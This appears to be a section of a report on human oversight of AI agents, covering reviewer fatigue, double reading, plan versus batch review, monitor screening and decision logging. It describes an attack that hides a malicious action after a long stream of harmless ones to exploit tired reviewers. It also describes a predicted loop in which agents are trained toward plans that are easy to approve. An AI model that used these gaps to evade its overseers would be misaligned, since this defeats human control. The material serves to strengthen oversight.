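In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe compared this arrangement with a single reader who spends the time saved searching for planted targets. Their volunteers looked for simulated tumours, and the planted ones raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The single readers had more hits and more false alarms than the pairs, but were about as good at telling tumours from non-tumours. Only seven pairs took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

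A second overseer adds less when both overseers miss the same errors. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss many faint ones consistently. Wolfe's paired searchers also tended to miss the same targets. A second overseer should therefore help most with obvious errors that the first happened to overlook.

The table returns to the agent that makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in 10,000 actions. Each overseer's line is two standard deviations above the peak for acceptable actions, and their impressions are independent:

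| What triggers an intervention | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer working alone objects | 84 | 16 | 223 |
| Either of two overseers objects | 97 | 29 | 441 |
| Both overseers object | 71 | 3 | 5 |

If either overseer can intervene, the pair catches more errors of both kinds but raises nearly twice as many false alarms, much as one overseer with a lower criterion would. If both have to agree, almost all the interventions are correct, but they include more than 20 obvious errors for each subtle one. The middle row, where either can intervene, is optimistic because the two overseers may miss the same subtle errors. If they miss exactly the same ones, the pair catches 16 subtle errors instead of 29, and adding the second overseer leaves the sample slightly more skewed towards obvious errors.

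Two overseers may also each check less because they expect the other to check. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they analysed a hiring system with two designated overseers. An organisation can reduce it by hiding each person's decision from the other. It should also log the decisions separately, because the overlap between them helps estimate how many errors both missed.

### Reviewing plans or finished work

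*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. The practice an overseer uses affects both which errors they can see and how late they intervene.

Someone who reviews a plan can correct a bad approach before the agent acts on it, which removes most of the delay. But the plan can't show mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The resulting record would contain many objections to strategy but few to execution.

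Overseers can more easily notice how actions combine when they review finished work. Reading a password, writing it to a public file and publishing the file might each look routine in a permission prompt, but together they leak the password. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes at once. By then, some of the harm may already have happened. A list of changed files also leaves out actions that changed no file, such as sending data elsewhere. And if the overseer rejects the whole batch, the developer still has to work out which action was wrong.

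People can also become less critical of finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical change did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period.

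Approvals rose more closely with each reviewer's experience than with calendar time, so better agents are probably not the main explanation. But the study has no count of missed errors, and some reviewers may have learned which flaws were safe to ignore.

### Showing people fewer actions

A monitor can screen an agent's actions and ask the overseer only about the risky ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the monitor asks too often. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the overseer catches a dangerous action is

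r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the overseer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the overseer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan combined this model with a language model's risk scores for 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got past both the monitor and the simulated overseer:

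| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything for review was less safe than letting the monitor approve about a third of the actions. A small invented example shows why. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, and C is 25. A selective monitor sends 40 actions for review, including eight of the errors. A cautious one sends 120, including all ten. If the errors are evenly spread, the overseer catches 94% of those in the short list and 50% of those in the long one:

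| | Selective monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 120 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 7.5 | 5 |
| Errors the overseer approves | 0.5 | 5 |
| Errors the overseer never sees | 2 | 0 |

Tripling the prompts loses a third of the useful corrections. It also does more damage to the training data, because humans have now approved half of the errors. No human judged the two errors that the selective monitor let through, and a developer who knows this can leave them unlabeled.

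Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real people. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which matches the direction of the curve. But they blocked only about 17% even at the start, so the model's fresh overseer is far too good at catching errors. The model also leaves out a possible benefit of screening. Errors make up 20% of the short list and 8% of the long one, and people are usually more willing to object when errors are more common.

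An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. In another simulation with C = 25, a malicious action followed a stream of harmless ones. When the monitor sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, a stream of 50 got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack succeeded only once the stream reached about 100 actions.

Choosing what to send is harder than it may appear from the model, because reviewers disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three reviewer roles. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the reviewers were simulated, this figure is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree.

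Screening also prevents the overseer from correcting whatever the monitor passes. Turan suggests adjusting the monitor over time, using what reviewers approve and reject as well as the dangerous actions that were missed. If the developer used only the approvals and rejections, the monitor would gradually stop flagging the errors that reviewers tend to approve, unless it also sent them a small random sample of the actions it would normally pass.

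### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer", come from the way developers design agents. An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow, interrupts people for approvals, and does the work that would have kept their skills up.

They also describe how training could make this worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours plans that are easy to approve, and people examine those plans even less. This can happen if the developer treats approval as a measure of quality, even without any intention to exploit tired people.

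The loop is a prediction, and the paper documents no agent that has gone through it. Much of the evidence for declining skill comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots and people's own reports. The mammogram readers did not get measurably worse at finding cancer during long sessions, but they were still doing the expert work themselves, so their results are weak evidence about people who hand the work to an agent for months. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a changing plan.

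The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into several layers. One person watches and corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. This could help people notice errors that aren't apparent from any single output. If a coding agent mishandles back-to-back classes in 50 timetables, a developer who reads the complaints together may notice a pattern that each overseer missed.

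One study applied its template for documenting oversight arrangements to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template exposed unclear responsibilities, but the study did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

Breaks, planted errors and second reviewers have the most direct experimental support of the measures in these two papers, mostly from studies of people searching images. The case for rotation, reviewing work in batches and separating overseers from those who benefit from approval rests more on argument and on research in related fields. Mitchell and colleagues say two of their proposals are new. One is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires.

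### What to record

Most of these biases are easier to correct if the log describes the conditions of each decision. Here are two invented approvals of the same request to run a script, both of which an ordinary log would record as "accept":

| | First approval | Second approval |
|---|---|---|
| What was on screen | The full script | The script's name |
| Time since the last break | 6 minutes | 95 minutes |
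| Earlier prompts since the break | 4 | 71 |
| Time from display to answer | 38 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Confidence that the action was safe | 4 out of 5 | No answer |
| Opened the script | Yes | No |

When an overseer lets a script through, that is reasonable evidence that the script was acceptable if they opened it, but hardly any evidence if they didn't. A developer should treat the label on an unopened script as missing. Opening a file doesn't prove that someone noticed what was in it, since radiologists have looked straight at an image of a gorilla in a scan and missed it. But not opening the file rules out most ways of noticing.

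The record of what was on screen should include any risk rating the overseer saw. It should also list the actions that the monitor allowed without sending them for review, with the probability that each would have been sent. An auditor needs those probabilities to weight a sample correctly.

Exact times are more useful than a summary such as "session length". Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could compare several definitions of a break, from 10 minutes to eight hours, because the screening software had recorded the time of each decision. The log should also separate waiting from reading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers left fewer comments as they gained experience, but their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue. Someone who saw only the total time might have concluded that reviewers had become more careful.

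A developer who recorded the number of earlier prompts and planted some errors could measure the curve that Turan's model assumes. Confidence ratings help separate sensitivity from the criterion when false alarms are rare, but only if people also rate the actions they approve. Rating every decision would add to their workload, and a random sample is probably enough.

Such a log is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use it to judge staff, and that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. An overseer who knows that fast approvals look bad can open the file, wait 30 seconds and click "accept" without reading it.
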